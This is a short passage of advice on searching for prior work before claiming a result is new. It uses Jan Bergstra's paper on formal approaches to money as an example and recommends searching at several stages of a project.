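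In some subjects no search will be thorough. Jan Bergstra's *Formaleuros, Formalbitcoins, and Virtual Monies*, a revision of a paper he wrote in 2010, applies methods from theoretical computer science to the study of money, where he thought it might be impossible to get to know much of the existing work. He surveyed what he had managed to read, and suggested treating novelty as something that becomes clear only in the long run instead of claiming it on publication. A forum writer could likewise list the fields and terms they had searched, so that a reader from another discipline would know where the writer hadn't looked.

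Searches take little effort, so it is practical to search at each of the three stages. The search before the attempt can be brief, since it is mainly meant to catch a problem that has a well-known name and a textbook answer. The last search should be the most careful, and preferably someone else should do it.
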